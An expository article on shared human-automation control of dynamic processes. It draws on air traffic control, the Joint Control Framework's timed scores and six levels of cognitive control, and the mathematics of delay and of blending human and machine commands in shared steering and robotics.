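# Joint Human-Automation Control Loops: How Control of a Dynamic Process Is Shared and Where Delegation Shifts Authority

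## The basics of control loops, operators and automation

In a joint human-automation control loop, a person and a machine control the same changing process. For example, a driver and a lane-keeping system guide one car, and a plant operator and a set of automatic regulators run one distillation column. Control engineering provides the theory of how such a process responds to whatever acts on it. Most of what researchers know about the person's part comes from human factors, the study of people at work with machines. The central question is whether a person who hands some of the work to a machine still directs the process or becomes one component of a system that someone or something else directs.

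The *subject* is the agent, human or machine, that tries to control a process, called the *object process*.

### The air traffic setting

An en-route air traffic controller manages cruising aircraft within a block of airspace called a sector. Every pair of aircraft in the sector must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so one may pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them. If two aircraft are on course to lose both separations at once, which is called a conflict, the controller asks one of the pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed.

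A software tool helps by predicting conflicts. It projects each flight forward from its position, speed and flight plan, and marks the pairs whose projected paths come too close. The tool only warns the controller, who decides what to do and talks to the pilots.

Each flight is an object process with several subjects at once. The autopilot holds a heading, the pilot sets the autopilot, and the controller tells the pilot which heading to fly. The controller usually doesn't work alone either. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, use air traffic control as a case of joint thinking and acting. A radar controller and a planning controller detect and solve conflicts in the same sector, the first at the tactical level and the second at the planning level. They share some functions.

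### How a control loop works

Suppose two aircraft fly the same route at the same height and speed, one 7 miles behind the other, and the controller would like 8 miles between them to leave more margin over the minimum. The goal is 8 miles, and the radar display gives the measurement, 7 miles. Comparing the two gives an error of 1 mile. The controller acts by asking the pilot behind to slow by 20 knots. The effect on the process is that the gap widens by a mile every three minutes. The controller watches the gap widen on the display, compares it with the goal again, and asks the pilot to return to the old speed when it reaches 8 miles.

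That circuit is a *control loop* because the effect of one action returns as the next measurement. The perception, decision and action points are the moments when the subject takes in information, decides what to do and does it. The goal always belongs to somebody. Flemisch and colleagues stress that what counts as a good situation depends on the controlling agent, and that other parties may hold different values. For example, the airline whose aircraft has just slowed down would probably have preferred the 7 miles.

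*Feedback* control measures the outcome and acts to reduce any error, so it can't act until an error exists. *Feedforward* control acts on a prediction, before the error appears. A driver uses both, turning the wheel for the bend ahead and then making small corrections when wind or the road surface pushes the car off line. The conflict tool lets the controller use feedforward. It can mark two aircraft on crossing tracks while they are still 60 miles apart and their measured separation shows no problem. But the prediction depends on the accuracy of its model. If the forecast wind is wrong, a turn ordered ten minutes early may be too small, and the controller will find out only by checking the display later. Engineers call control without this later check *open-loop* and control with it *closed-loop*.

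Flemisch and colleagues extend feedforward to include influence exerted long before an action, which they call indirect control. For example, societies and organisations write rules of engagement and train soldiers in them or build them into machines, shaping actions that nobody has yet thought of taking. The 5-mile minimum shapes every controller's actions in the same way. Flemisch and colleagues add that with enough time and complexity, the outcome becomes so unpredictable that most people involved would no longer call this control.

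*Delay* is the time between an action and the moment its effect shows in the measurement. A shower demonstrates the trouble it makes. The water runs at 30 degrees, the bather wants 40, and at each step the bather turns the tap by exactly the shortfall. With no delay the water reaches 40 at the first turn and stays there. Now let the bather feel the water one step late. The temperatures run 30, 40, 50, 50, 40, 30, 30, 40 and so on without end, because the bather keeps correcting an error that an earlier turn has already removed. In symbols, with target $r$, temperature $y$ and gain $K$ (the share of the felt error that the bather corrects at each step),

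$$y_{t+1} = y_t + K\,(r - y_{t-1}).$$

The endless swing occurs when $K = 1$. With $K = 1/4$, the water climbs through 32.5, 35, 36.9 and 38.1 towards 40 without overshooting.

When a process responds with a delay, an operator can make small corrections, or can know the process well enough to act without waiting. "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) describes both kinds of operator. An experienced operator brings the process smoothly to its new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, especially the sense of gain and timing. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring automation may therefore take over as a novice, wait for feedback, and then struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a system fault or from their own misjudged action.

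An air traffic controller's control loop has several delays. The radar picture refreshes only every few seconds, the pilot has to hear the instruction and read it back, and a heavy aircraft takes a while to turn.

### Processes that move on their own

A dynamic process keeps changing while the operator does nothing, so inaction has consequences. In self-paced work such as typing, the text stays the same until the typist resumes. But when two airliners approach head-on at 480 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by 16 nautical miles a minute. If a controller takes thirty seconds to think, the aircraft are 8 nautical miles closer together.

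The process sets the pace of the work, which has little to do with the operator's manual task. For example, a stenographer who captions live television has to keep up with the speaker, and a backlog grows whenever the stenographer stops typing.

The process that an air traffic controller steers already contains control loops, because each aircraft has a crew and an autopilot that keep it flying without the controller's instructions. For long stretches, the traffic needs nothing from the controller, so a lapse of attention can go unnoticed until two flights converge.

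### Manual, shared, traded and supervisory control

Under *manual control* the person runs the whole loop, as someone on an ordinary bicycle does.

Under *shared control*, the person and the automation act on the same process at the same time. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two people carrying a small table through a room, who both bear the load and steer. A plain wagon in place of one of them would only help with the weight, but a robot that senses obstacles and keeps the table away from them would share control with the remaining person. An everyday example is a lane-keeping motor that pushes gently on the steering wheel while the driver holds it.

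In *traded control*, the human and the automation take turns. A driver who lets the car park itself and then takes the wheel again to drive off has traded control twice.

In *supervisory control*, a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while automation runs the inner loop. For example, a cook sets an oven to 200 degrees, and the thermostat switches the heating element on and off. The cook looks in now and then and turns the dial down if the crust browns too fast.

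These forms of control overlap more than their definitions suggest. Flemisch and colleagues count supervisory control as a special form of traded control because the supervisor can take over when danger appears. They also allow different forms at different layers of a task. For example, a driver might share the steering with the car while the car alone plans the route. A single layer can also combine forms. In H-Mode, a driving concept modelled on horse and rider, the "Tight Rein" setting gives the human about 80 per cent of the control and the machine 20, "Loose Rein" reverses the proportions, and "Secured Rein" leaves everything to the machine. The human and machine share control in the first two settings and trade it when they move between settings.

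Supervising automation is often harder than it looks. Flemisch and colleagues report that drivers find it hard to keep up supervisory control for long and need time to return to manual control. Drivers spend part of that time moving their hands and feet back to the controls, but most of it working out what is happening around the car. Supervisors also need the skills that the automation has left unused. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that unskilled supervisors would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

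The air traffic controller fits the supervisory form by setting headings and levels, watching, and intervening. Unusually, the inner loops contain pilots as well as autopilots, and the controller can reach them only by voice or message. In the table example, the controller would be a third person in the room who calls out "turn around". Engineers mostly reserve *shared control* for physical control, and Flemisch and colleagues advise anyone who extends the term to spoken guidance to say so openly.

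### Ability, authority, responsibility and control

Whether that third person controls the table depends on how strongly the calling-out influences it. Flemisch and colleagues define control as influencing a situation strongly enough that it moves towards, or stays within, what the controlling agent prefers. Anything weaker is only influence. Their 2024 chapter adds that an agent may still have influence but no longer has control when other parties push the situation too hard.

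In ordinary speech, people also use "control" to mean three other things. *Ability* is having what is needed to perceive, choose and act, including time and tools. *Authority* is what an agent is permitted to decide or do, including whether it may override another agent. *Responsibility* is a duty that somebody assigns beforehand and a liability to blame afterwards.

Ability, authority, responsibility and control can easily be separated. An air traffic controller with three conflicts at once and a crowded radio frequency still has full authority over the sector and full responsibility for it, but may no longer be able to cope. A better conflict tool might work out an excellent avoiding turn but have no authority to send it to the aircraft. A controller with the ability, authority and responsibility to separate two aircraft may be looking at the other side of the display, in which case nobody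 is controlling that pair.

Flemisch and colleagues argue that an agent should have authority before it exercises control. A related and sensible rule for designers is that no agent should have more authority than its ability warrants, or more responsibility than its authority covers. The worst breach of this rule is when automation does the whole job but the person still bears all the blame.

The rule needs a qualification, because a person can be to blame for a choice made before the moment of failure. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a drunk driver who causes an accident. The driver could not perceive or steer well enough to avoid the crash, but is still blameworthy for having chosen to drink before a drive. They draw a parallel with AI-based systems that have some autonomy, and it also applies to simpler machines. An operator who switches on automation in conditions it cannot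 handle may be to blame for an outcome that, minutes later, no operator could have prevented.

### People and machines as one joint cognitive system

For much of the twentieth century, designers saw people and machines as competing for the same tasks. In a set of slides, Hollnagel (2018) summarizes the view that humans are too imprecise, variable and slow, that their variability causes accidents, and that automation should take over from them. Designers listed what people and machines each do well and assigned tasks accordingly. Air traffic control was an early application of this method. The best-known list appeared in a 1951 Ohio State University report on human engineering for air navigation and traffic control, which Hollnagel cites.

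Theory was divided in the same way. Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau observe in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* that models of driving came either from guidance and control or from human factors. Hollnagel and Lind hold that neither control theory nor human factors offers a workable way to handle the complexity of modern systems.

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods offered the alternative in *Cognitive systems engineering*, first published in 1983 (reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods, 1999). They start from the *cognitive system*, an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and modify its actions, rather than breaking a man-machine system into parts as one would a mechanism. The operator has a model of the machine, and the machine embodies an image of the operator. For instance, a conflict tool that warns eight minutes ahead reflects its designer's guess about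 how early a controller wants to know.

A *joint cognitive system* is a cognitive system together with at least one other cognitive system, or with objects or rules that it uses in its work. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding cognitive work*, takes this definition from Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 book. The controller, the conflict tool and the 5-mile rule together form a joint cognitive system. A whole team does too. *Work with technology* says that "man" in "man-machine system" should be read as everyone the joint system needs to function, and gives a team of air traffic controllers as its example.

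Hollnagel and Woods argue for a single unit of analysis because its parts change one another. Sanderson describes a triad of agents, artefacts and the outside world, and argues that nobody can study the three separately and add up the results. How well a controller spots conflicts depends on what the tool displays, which depends on the traffic, which in turn depends on the instructions the controller gave five minutes earlier. A laboratory test of either the controller or the tool alone would measure something that never occurs at work. Studying them together is harder because it requires qualified people, realistic demands and representative tools all at once. The evidence for the approach comes mostly from close study of successes and failures in many industries, and much less from experiments that compare it with the older method.

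The joint view also replaced a picture of the person as a processor of incoming information. *Cognitive systems*, Bade's (2008) review of the 2005 book, quotes the book's complaint that older theories modelled people as responding to information when in fact they search for it and select it. Bade also distinguishes between a tool that works as an amplifier, extending what the operator can perceive and do, and one that works as an interpreter, standing between the operator and the process so that the operator comes to know the display and only a little of what lies behind it. The conflict tool is an amplifier for a controller who uses it to check a mental picture of the traffic, but an interpreter for one who has no separate picture and waits for the tool to mark a pair.

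Treating the human and the automation as one unit does not settle who directs it. According to Bade, Hollnagel and Woods say that a joint system often has the same purpose as its human part, but that larger entities such as organisations may have purposes of their own. Every aircraft in a sector can therefore be safely separated even though the controller has little say over the goals of the whole system.

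## Perception, decision and action points in a shared loop

To find out who directs a joint system, an analyst needs a record of who noticed something, who decided what to do about it, who acted, and when. The Joint Control Framework is a method for making this record. Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden developed it from earlier models in cognitive systems engineering and have applied it to aircraft, ships, trains and drones.

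### Points on a timeline

The framework pairs a subject with an object process, such as an air traffic controller with a flight, and marks the perception, decision and action points at which they interact. Reading an aircraft's height from its radar label is a perception point. At a decision point, the subject may decide what is happening as well as what to do about it. An action point may gather information about the process without changing it, as when a controller asks a pilot, "What is your heading?"

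Analysts draw these points on a *score*, which resembles sheet music, with six horizontal lines for six kinds of control work. Time runs from left to right, and each point is a dot on one of the lines. Every pairing of a subject with a process gets its own score, and the analyst stacks the scores on a common timeline. For example, a controller who watches a whole sector has one score, and a conflict tool that watches the same sector has another. If the controller starts working on two aircraft that are getting too close, that work gets a third score.

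Perception and action points usually leave traces, such as camera footage of the controller's eyes, recordings of radio calls and computer logs of clicks, but decisions leave no trace of their own. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, describes decision points as mostly internal to the subject, although they affect the process through the actions that follow.

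The analyst therefore has to infer a decision from what the subject did before and after it, or ask the subject. Inference fails in some ordinary cases. A controller who sees two aircraft converging and decides to wait a minute looks just like one who hasn't seen them. A controller who turns an aircraft to keep it clear of another may give the same instruction as one who turns it to shorten its route. Asking during the work interrupts it, and subjects asked afterwards tend to give a tidier account than what happened.

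Perception is also only partly visible. An eye tracker records where the controller looked, but not whether the controller took anything in. Scanning a busy display may take half a minute, and a decision may form slowly, but drawing either as a single point doesn't show how long it took. Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius (2021) acknowledge this simplification in *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*.

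### Six levels of cognitive control

The six lines of the score represent the *levels of cognitive control*. The lowest level is handling physical things, and the highest is identifying the kind of situation. Air traffic control has examples of all six.

Level 1, *physical*, covers particular objects, their current state, and direct actions on them or on the controls. Examples include reading that an aircraft is at 36,000 feet and clicking on its label.

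Level 2, *implementation*, covers how to carry out a plan in a particular case. For example, the controller decides to turn this aircraft ten degrees right, given how tightly it can turn. The radar display's projected path lines and the conflict tool's warnings also belong at this level because they concern what particular aircraft are about to do.

Level 3, *generic plans*, covers recurring solutions and patterns. Controllers have a stock of ways to solve a conflict, such as changing one aircraft's height or turning it behind the other. A plan to turn one aircraft behind the other stays at level 3 until somebody decides which aircraft will turn and by how much. Recognising a familiar traffic pattern is also part of level 3.

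Level 4, *values*, covers how much of each goal is enough and what to give up when two goals conflict. Nylin and colleagues mention a typical rule that keeps aircraft at least 2.5 nautical miles from the border of a neighbouring sector. This is half the required separation, so two aircraft on opposite sides of the border will be at least 5 miles apart. A controller considering whether a shorter route justifies asking the neighbouring sector for an exception is working at level 4.

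Level 5 covers the *goals* of the work, which the framework calls "effects". En-route controllers have to keep aircraft apart and keep traffic moving efficiently. They don't choose these goals and can't change them. Their task is to find and deal with traffic that threatens a goal.

Level 6, *frames*, covers what kind of situation the controller is dealing with. An aircraft that has left its route may be lost, avoiding a thunderstorm or handling an emergency, and the controller will respond differently in each case. The framework takes its levels from an older hierarchy that has goals at the top, and adds frames above them because people can interpret the same traffic as different situations.

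A controller doesn't have to go through the levels in order, and may start from a pattern at level 3, jump to a frame at level 6, and then drop to level 1 to check a height.

The level of cognitive control differs from the *level of automation*, which is how much of a given task the machine does rather than the human. Nylin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary future system in which automation solves most conflicts and a controller sets the goals. Flight SAS123 is about to cross behind KLM456 at less than the minimum distance. The most efficient solution is a slight right turn for SAS123, but this would take it 1.7 miles closer to the next sector than the rules allow. The automation has no authority to arrange an exception, so it has to consult the controller.

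It could ask whether to turn SAS123 left or right, which is a level 3 question. Or it could ask permission to fly 1.7 miles closer to the border than the rules allow, adding that it has found no conflicting traffic on the other side. Nylin and colleagues place this wording at level 5 because it presents the problem as a choice between a rule and a more efficient route.

In both cases, the automation finds the conflict, works out the options and leaves the choice to the controller. Nylin and colleagues argue that a controller who hears only "left or right?" has to study the radar display to find the reason for the question, but can answer the other question almost at once. They base this on scores they drew for a scripted simulation, and they don't report a trial in which controllers answered both questions.

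### From noticing a pattern to instructing an aircraft

Suppose aircraft A is flying north and aircraft B east, at the same height and both at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. A is 40 miles short of the point where their tracks cross, and B is 42 miles short. If nobody acts, they will pass 1.4 miles apart in about five minutes.

The timeline below shows the controller's work on this pair, with invented times in minutes and seconds. P is a perception point, D a decision point and A an action point.

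| Level | 0:00 | 0:02 | 0:04 | 0:07 | 0:10 | 0:13 | 0:16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Frames | | D | | | | | |
| 5 Goals | | | D | | | | |
| 4 Values | | | | D | | | |
| 3 Generic plans | P | | | | D | | |
| 2 Implementation | | | | | | D | |
| 1 Physical | | | | | | | A |

At 0:00, the controller notices two tracks heading for the same point at the same altitude. This is a pattern, so the perception point goes on level 3. Two seconds later, the controller decides that this is a conflict rather than just busy airspace. That frame brings in two goals, to keep the aircraft apart and to avoid sending either of them far out of its way. At 0:07, the controller weighs these goals and accepts a little extra flying in return for some margin over the 5-mile minimum separation.

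The plan at 0:10 is for one aircraft to turn behind the other. B will reach the crossing point later, so B is the natural one to turn. The controller considers whether B can make the turn in time and at 0:13 settles on ten degrees to the right. At 0:16 the controller radios the new heading to B's pilot.

If B is on its new heading by 0:30, the two aircraft will pass about 6 miles apart. If the controller had noticed the pattern two minutes later and then taken the same steps, the aircraft would pass about 4 miles apart, less than the minimum. The two scores would have the same points at the same levels and would differ only in when those points occur.

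After giving the instruction, the controller listens to the pilot's read-back, watches the gap between the aircraft for several minutes, and then sends aircraft B back to its route. A conflict that takes sixteen seconds to solve can therefore occupy some of the controller's attention for another five minutes.

### A score timed to the second

The orderly descent from level 6 to level 1 is unusual. Lundberg and colleagues drew a less orderly score from a real recording. They had built a simulator of drone traffic over a city, where the drones are too many and too fast for an operator to steer one by one, so the operator closes off parts of the airspace and assigns flight levels to whole delivery services.

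The researchers ran the scenario several times themselves. In it, two parcel companies want to fly from neighbouring hubs, and the operator tests their plans in the simulator before approving them. Drones can dodge one another using their own sensors, but each dodge uses energy and makes deliveries less predictable, so a good plan involves few dodges.

At 0:16, the operator sees that the two services' routes cross and treats this as a possible conflict. The operator inspects both plans, sees that both use the same altitudes, and starts the simulated traffic. At 1:06 the operator speeds up the simulation, and the predicted conflicts appear two seconds later. Some are directly over the hubs, where one company's drones could fly through the other's take-offs and landings. At 1:47 the operator puts a zone around each hub that admits only that hub's own drones. In another fast run, the services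 still conflict in the space between the hubs, so at 2:40 the operator changes the flight levels of one of them. After a last check, the operator decides at 3:23 that the conflicts are solved.

The published list for this episode contains fifteen perception points, ten decision points and six action points. Every perception and every action is at level 2 or 3, and every decision is at level 4, 5 or 6. The operator could see routes, drones and predicted conflicts on the screen, but had to judge how many conflicts were too many. Lundberg and colleagues find that four times in the episode, the operator makes a judgement at a high level, acts at a lower one, inspects the result and then judges again.

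The list also shows how much a score depends on the analyst's judgement. Three decisions, at levels 4, 5 and 6, have the same time, 1:33. Nobody can time three thoughts to the same second by watching, so the researchers must have placed them where the operator's behaviour suggested. They also recorded the click that speeds up the simulation as a perception point, because the operator clicked to see more, though another analyst might reasonably have called it an action.

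### Late discovery in air, vessel and train traffic

A study published in 2024 used the framework to compare en-route air traffic control, vessel traffic service and train traffic management in Sweden. In vessel traffic service, officers watch ships in port entrances and other difficult waters. They can give information and advice by radio, but the master of each ship stays responsible for its course. In train traffic management, controllers set signals and switches ahead of each train. Automatic systems handle most of the safety, so the controllers concentrate on delays.

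The researchers held two full-day workshops with current or recent operators. In the first, they and the operators chose a problem common to all three domains, a deviation that somebody could have handled better. Experts in each domain then prepared one scenario as a sequence of images. Eight experts attended the scenario sessions in the second workshop, three for ships, three for trains and two for aircraft. A third air traffic expert couldn't come. All eight had more than five years of experience.

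The experts first said whether the scenario was realistic. They then worked alone for ten minutes, writing on sticky notes what they would decide and do, what information they would need, and which equipment they would get it from. Each group put its notes in order on a whiteboard, using different colours for perceptions, decisions, actions and equipment. A moderator helped them place the notes on the six levels. At this stage, each scenario had a single score.

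After the workshop, the researchers worked out which subject was dealing with which process and divided the single score accordingly. The air traffic scenario, for example, became separate scores for the controller's general monitoring, the tool's monitoring and the individual problems the controller handled. A specialist in the method then went through the levels with the researchers who knew each domain. They also added a few symbols. One marks when information about the deviation first became visible, and another marks when the operator drew a conclusion from it. The time between the two is the delay in noticing.

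In the air traffic episode, the controller has already dealt with a conflict between aircraft A and B, but it starts to develop again while the controller is busy with a call about a more direct route for aircraft D. The conflict tool detects and displays the new conflict, and the radar display shows the positions and heights from which the controller could work it out, but the controller isn't attending to either display. The controller perceives the conflict about four to five minutes after the tool's first warning and acts just in time to keep the aircraft separated.

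The tool's early warnings didn't help much, partly because uncertain wind forecasts make its early predictions less reliable than its late ones, and some of the conflicts it marks will never happen. The controller has to look at the warnings before judging which ones need action and when. A tool can therefore detect a conflict first without anyone starting to solve it.

In the vessel episode, an officer is answering a call from one ship when a second ship misses a turn in the channel and heads towards shallow water. No automation detects this. After finishing the call, the officer goes back to scanning the traffic and sees that the second ship is out of place. The officer doesn't know why it is there and can't order it to turn, so the officer has to contact the ship, work out with its crew what has happened, and suggest a way out while the danger grows. Of the three episodes, this one keeps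 the operator away from general monitoring the longest.

A train controller, not distracted by any call, overlooks the small white symbol on the display that represents a signal at stop when it should be at go. The train stops and the driver phones. The controller checks that the track is safe and changes the signal. Nobody is in danger, because the automatic system prevents trains from passing a stop signal, but at least one train has stopped unnecessarily and the controller must deal with the knock-on effects.

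In all three episodes, the information was available for some time before the operator noticed the problem. The displays mostly showed it at level 1, as positions, heights, speeds and signal settings. Only the air traffic tool displayed level 2 information, a predicted conflict. The operators had to work out for themselves that a ship's position meant it had missed its turn, or that two aircraft needed separating, and then decide what to do. The researchers conclude that the automation did little of the cognitive work.

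Every episode contained a delay partly because the operators and researchers had looked for a deviation whose handling could be improved and had settled on late discovery. The study describes where the delay arises and what the operator is doing in the meantime, but it can't establish how often operators miss things or whether late discovery is their most serious problem.

The researchers held workshops in which experts reconstructed typical events from experience, because such episodes are rare in normal work and hard to produce on demand in a simulator, especially in comparable form for aircraft, ships and trains. Nobody observed these events as they happened, so the times are estimates, including the four to five minutes in the air traffic case. The researchers say that exact timing was not their focus, and they drew the three comparison scores on different time scales, so line lengths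 can't be compared between scores. The study also used only eight experts and one scenario per domain, so other episodes may well look different. For example, decisions about trade-offs at level 4 hardly appeared, probably because a late discovery leaves no time to weigh alternatives.

The placement of points on levels is also not entirely settled. The researchers' example score puts the radio call to an aircraft at level 1, but their table of levels lists specific clearances (permissions and instructions for particular aircraft) under level 2. A one-level difference doesn't affect the main finding, because the displays and the operators' decisions were usually more than one level apart, but it would matter to anyone counting points and comparing the totals.

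### The process in focus and its framing

Traffic operators spend most of their time scanning everything for signs of trouble. When they find some, they single out the vehicles involved and work on those. In the framework, these vehicles form a *process in focus*, defined as one or more object processes that a subject singles out from general monitoring because of a common issue. Aircraft A and B were two separate flights until the controller saw a conflict between them, and then they became one process in focus. A process in focus may also include fixed things, such as an island that a ship has to avoid or a stretch of track.

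The operator therefore has to monitor the traffic, deal with the process in focus, and divide time and attention between the two. According to the 2024 study, the core problem lies in the shifts between them. The air traffic controller and the vessel officer were both doing necessary work on one problem while another grew. Similarly, in an earlier training scenario at an airport, a controller concentrating on one process missed an unwanted development on the runway.

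An operator creates a process in focus by framing it at level 6, and the frame affects every level below. If the vessel officer thinks a ship has missed its turn, the goal is to get it back to safe water, and the officer needs to look for information on depth and room to manoeuvre. If the officer thinks the ship has lost its steering, suggesting a turn is useless, and the officer should warn other ships.

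The three kinds of traffic control differ in who frames the situation. The vessel officer and the ship's crew have to agree on what is happening before they can do much about it. In air traffic control, the tool's designers set its frame, which defines a conflict as two projected flight plans that come too close. The controller can't rely on that alone, because a change of wind can bring two aircraft together even when both are following their instructions. The controller therefore has to keep comparing the conflicts the tool identifies with their own understanding of the situation.

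If the frames differ, the controller and the tool are no longer focused on the same processes. The controller may be treating A, B and C as one problem with a single solution, while the tool displays two separate conflicts. This mismatch takes up some of the controller's attention when the tool only gives warnings, but the researchers warn that if the automation also acts, the human and the machine could end up working against each other. If automation took over all the monitoring, the operator's problem would instead be moving between the processes it had picked out.

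The researchers doubt that brighter symbols or more alarms would solve late discovery by themselves, since the air traffic experts had a tool that displayed the conflict and still didn't regard it as fully effective. This is fairly weak evidence against alarms, as it rests on two experts and one imagined episode, and air traffic control already has a separate short-term alert for aircraft that are about to get too close. A better reason to be careful is that a symbol that draws attention to one conflict also draws it away from the rest of the traffic, where the controller may be looking for something the tool can't detect. The researchers prefer automation that takes account of what the operator is doing before it interrupts. It would have to recognise which process the operator is focusing on, and this focusing happens mostly in the operator's head.

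### What a score adds to a circular diagram

A circular diagram of a control loop, with arrows from perception to decision to action and back, shows the feedback clearly but not how long each step takes. The diagram of the air traffic episode would look the same whether the controller noticed the conflict after four seconds or four minutes.

A circle also represents only one loop at a time, but the air traffic episode involved several, and the trouble arose from how they overlapped. For any stretch of time, stacked scores let an analyst see the tool's detection of the conflict on one score, the controller's work on aircraft D on another, and no points on the score for the controller's work on A and B. The vertical position of the points also shows the distance between what the display provided and what the controller had to work out.

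The blank stretch may mean that the controller did nothing about A and B, or only that nobody recorded what the controller did. A controller who glanced at the pair, decided it could wait and went back to the call would leave the same gap unless somebody asked about it.

Even so, a score is more informative than a list of what the controller did. One earlier timeline of air traffic control contained only the controllers' instructions, which are a subset of the action points. In the episode with A and B, such a timeline would contain one late instruction. From that alone, an analyst couldn't tell whether the controller had noticed the conflict too late, or had noticed it early and waited too long.

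## How two simultaneous commands become one

When a driver and a lane-keeping system steer the same car, both can issue commands at the same moment, but the front wheels can take only one angle. A computer can set that angle by averaging the two commands or by letting only one through. With a motor on the steering column, the two inputs combine mechanically because the driver and the motor turn the same steering wheel.

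### How delay limits a human in the loop

One reason to add a machine at the action point is that people are slow. Suppose someone uses a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target and can see only the error between the two. The hand always moves a little after the error appears. The engineer Duane McRuer described this kind of tracking with the *crossover model*. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) applies it to pilots, who adapt to the aircraft they fly, so the model describes pilot and aircraft together. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) gives it as

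$$H(s) = K\,\frac{e^{-\tau s}}{s}.$$

Here $K$ is the gain and $\tau$ is the effective delay, which includes the lags of nerves and muscles. The $1/s$ means the correction builds up for as long as the error lasts.

The model holds near the *crossover frequency* $\omega$, where a swing in the error produces a correction of the same size. Engineers measure how far the correction lags behind the error in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. At 180° the correction arrives half a cycle late, when the error has already reversed, so it feeds the swing. The bather in the shower had this problem. The *phase margin* is the distance from that point. The gradual build-up of the correction accounts for 90° of lag and the delay for another $57.3\,\omega\tau$ degrees (57.3 converts radians to degrees), which leaves

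$$\text{phase margin} = 90^\circ - 57.3\,\omega\tau.$$

With $\omega$ = 3 radians per second, or about one swing every two seconds, and $\tau$ = 0.3 seconds, the margin is about 38°. If the person steers a vehicle remotely over a video link that adds 0.2 seconds of delay, the margin drops to 4°, and the vehicle weaves for a long time after every correction. The margin reaches zero at a total delay of about 0.52 seconds, and with any longer delay the swings grow. With the video link, the person can restore the 38° margin only by correcting more gently, at 1.8 radians per second, and then can't follow a fast-moving target.

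Feedforward control, such as steering for a bend ahead, partly avoids this limit. But people can't see a gust of wind coming, and a motor with a fast sensor can correct for it sooner than they can.

### Averaging the commands

The simplest way to combine a human command $u_h$ and an automation command $u_a$ is a weighted average, which engineers call *blending*:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_h + \alpha\,u_a.$$

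The weight $\alpha$ is the automation's share. At 0 the human steers alone, and at 1 the automation does. Some researchers define the weight the other way round. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020), for example, uses it for the human's share, so a weight of 0.8 can mean mostly automation in one paper and mostly human in another.

In *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), an operator drives a robot with a joypad while an obstacle-avoidance program computes its own velocity. The robot moves at the average of the two velocities. Each has a fixed weight of one half, which the researchers chose by rule of thumb.

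Equal weights don't give human and automation equal authority. Suppose $\alpha$ is one half, the automation holds 10° right, and the driver wants the car to go 10° left. The driver can get this by steering 30° left. In general, a driver who wants the result $u^*$ has to command

$$u_h = \frac{u^* - \alpha\,u_a}{1-\alpha},$$

which comes to 90° left when $\alpha$ is 0.8. For any $\alpha$ below 1, a driver who notices the mismatch and has enough travel on the wheel can therefore prevail over a fixed automation command. If the driver's wheel stops at 25°, the car will go no further than 7.5° left at equal weights. And if the automation responds to the result by steering further right, the outcome depends on which of them reaches a limit first.

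Systems with the same weight can also differ in who may change it. The joypad robot's design allows for versions in which the operator switches the blending on with a button and versions in which the robot does so itself. The weight is one half in both, but the robot may decide to intervene only in the second.

Designers can also vary $\alpha$ during a task. Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, set it to one minus the probability that the automation will fail. Their robot arm had to put a peg into a hole. The automation had only a rough estimate of the hole's position, while an operator could see the hole through a camera. Far from the surface, $\alpha$ is close to 1. It falls to 0.84 when the peg is one standard deviation from the hole's expected position, and to 0.5 at the expected position. The operator's share grows where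 the automation's information is worst. With shared control, the arm tolerated errors in the hole's position more than five times as large as it did alone.

In the experiment, $\alpha$ also flickered rapidly between human and machine when the two commands were far apart and the peg was near the hole. Smoothing $\alpha$ with a time constant of 0.08 seconds stopped the flicker.

Owan and colleagues' extension to several independent failures looks wrong. They set the automation's share of control to one minus the product of the failure probabilities. If one failure is 90 per cent likely and another 10 per cent, the automation keeps 91 per cent of the control, even though either failure alone might ruin the task.

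### When the average is worse than either command

Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead. The driver steers 10° left to go round it, and the automation steers 10° right. Either command would work. With left as negative and equal weights,

$$u = 0.5\,(-10^\circ) + 0.5\,(10^\circ) = 0^\circ,$$

and the car drives straight into the obstacle. Other weights help only if they are very unequal. If the car has to steer at least 6° to one side to get past, it hits the obstacle for every $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.8.

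Averaging fails here because the good commands lie on two sides with bad ones between them. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, derives blending as a special case of a broader probabilistic model. The derivation requires the models of the operator and of the automation to each have a single peak, with one best command and steadily worse ones on either side. An obstacle produces two peaks. Trautman proves that blending is in general suboptimal for a combined measure of safety, efficiency and agreement between operator and robot. The proof doesn't show how often blending causes trouble in practice. Averaging is harmless on an empty road, where both agents aim for the middle of the lane.

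Some commands can't be averaged. On a grid, for example, a robot told to go "up" by its operator and "right" by its software can't do something in between. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) solves this by blending probabilities, so the robot sometimes goes up and sometimes goes right. Applied to the obstacle, this would send the car left half the time and right half the time, and never straight on. But the computer would have to choose at random once and keep to that choice. If it chose again every tenth of a second, the lefts and rights would roughly cancel.

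### Choosing a command, filtering it or inferring the goal

A rule that picks one command avoids the danger of averaging the two. *Data-driven Koopman Operators for Model-based Shared Control of Human-Machine Systems* (Broad, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) describes automation that computes its own command and compares it with the operator's. It blocks the operator's command if the two don't match well enough, but never sends its own. In two studies with 16 participants each, people controlled the machine better with this help than without it. The automation learns how the machine behaves from recorded data and needs no information about the surroundings, so it can't guarantee that a command it lets through is safe.

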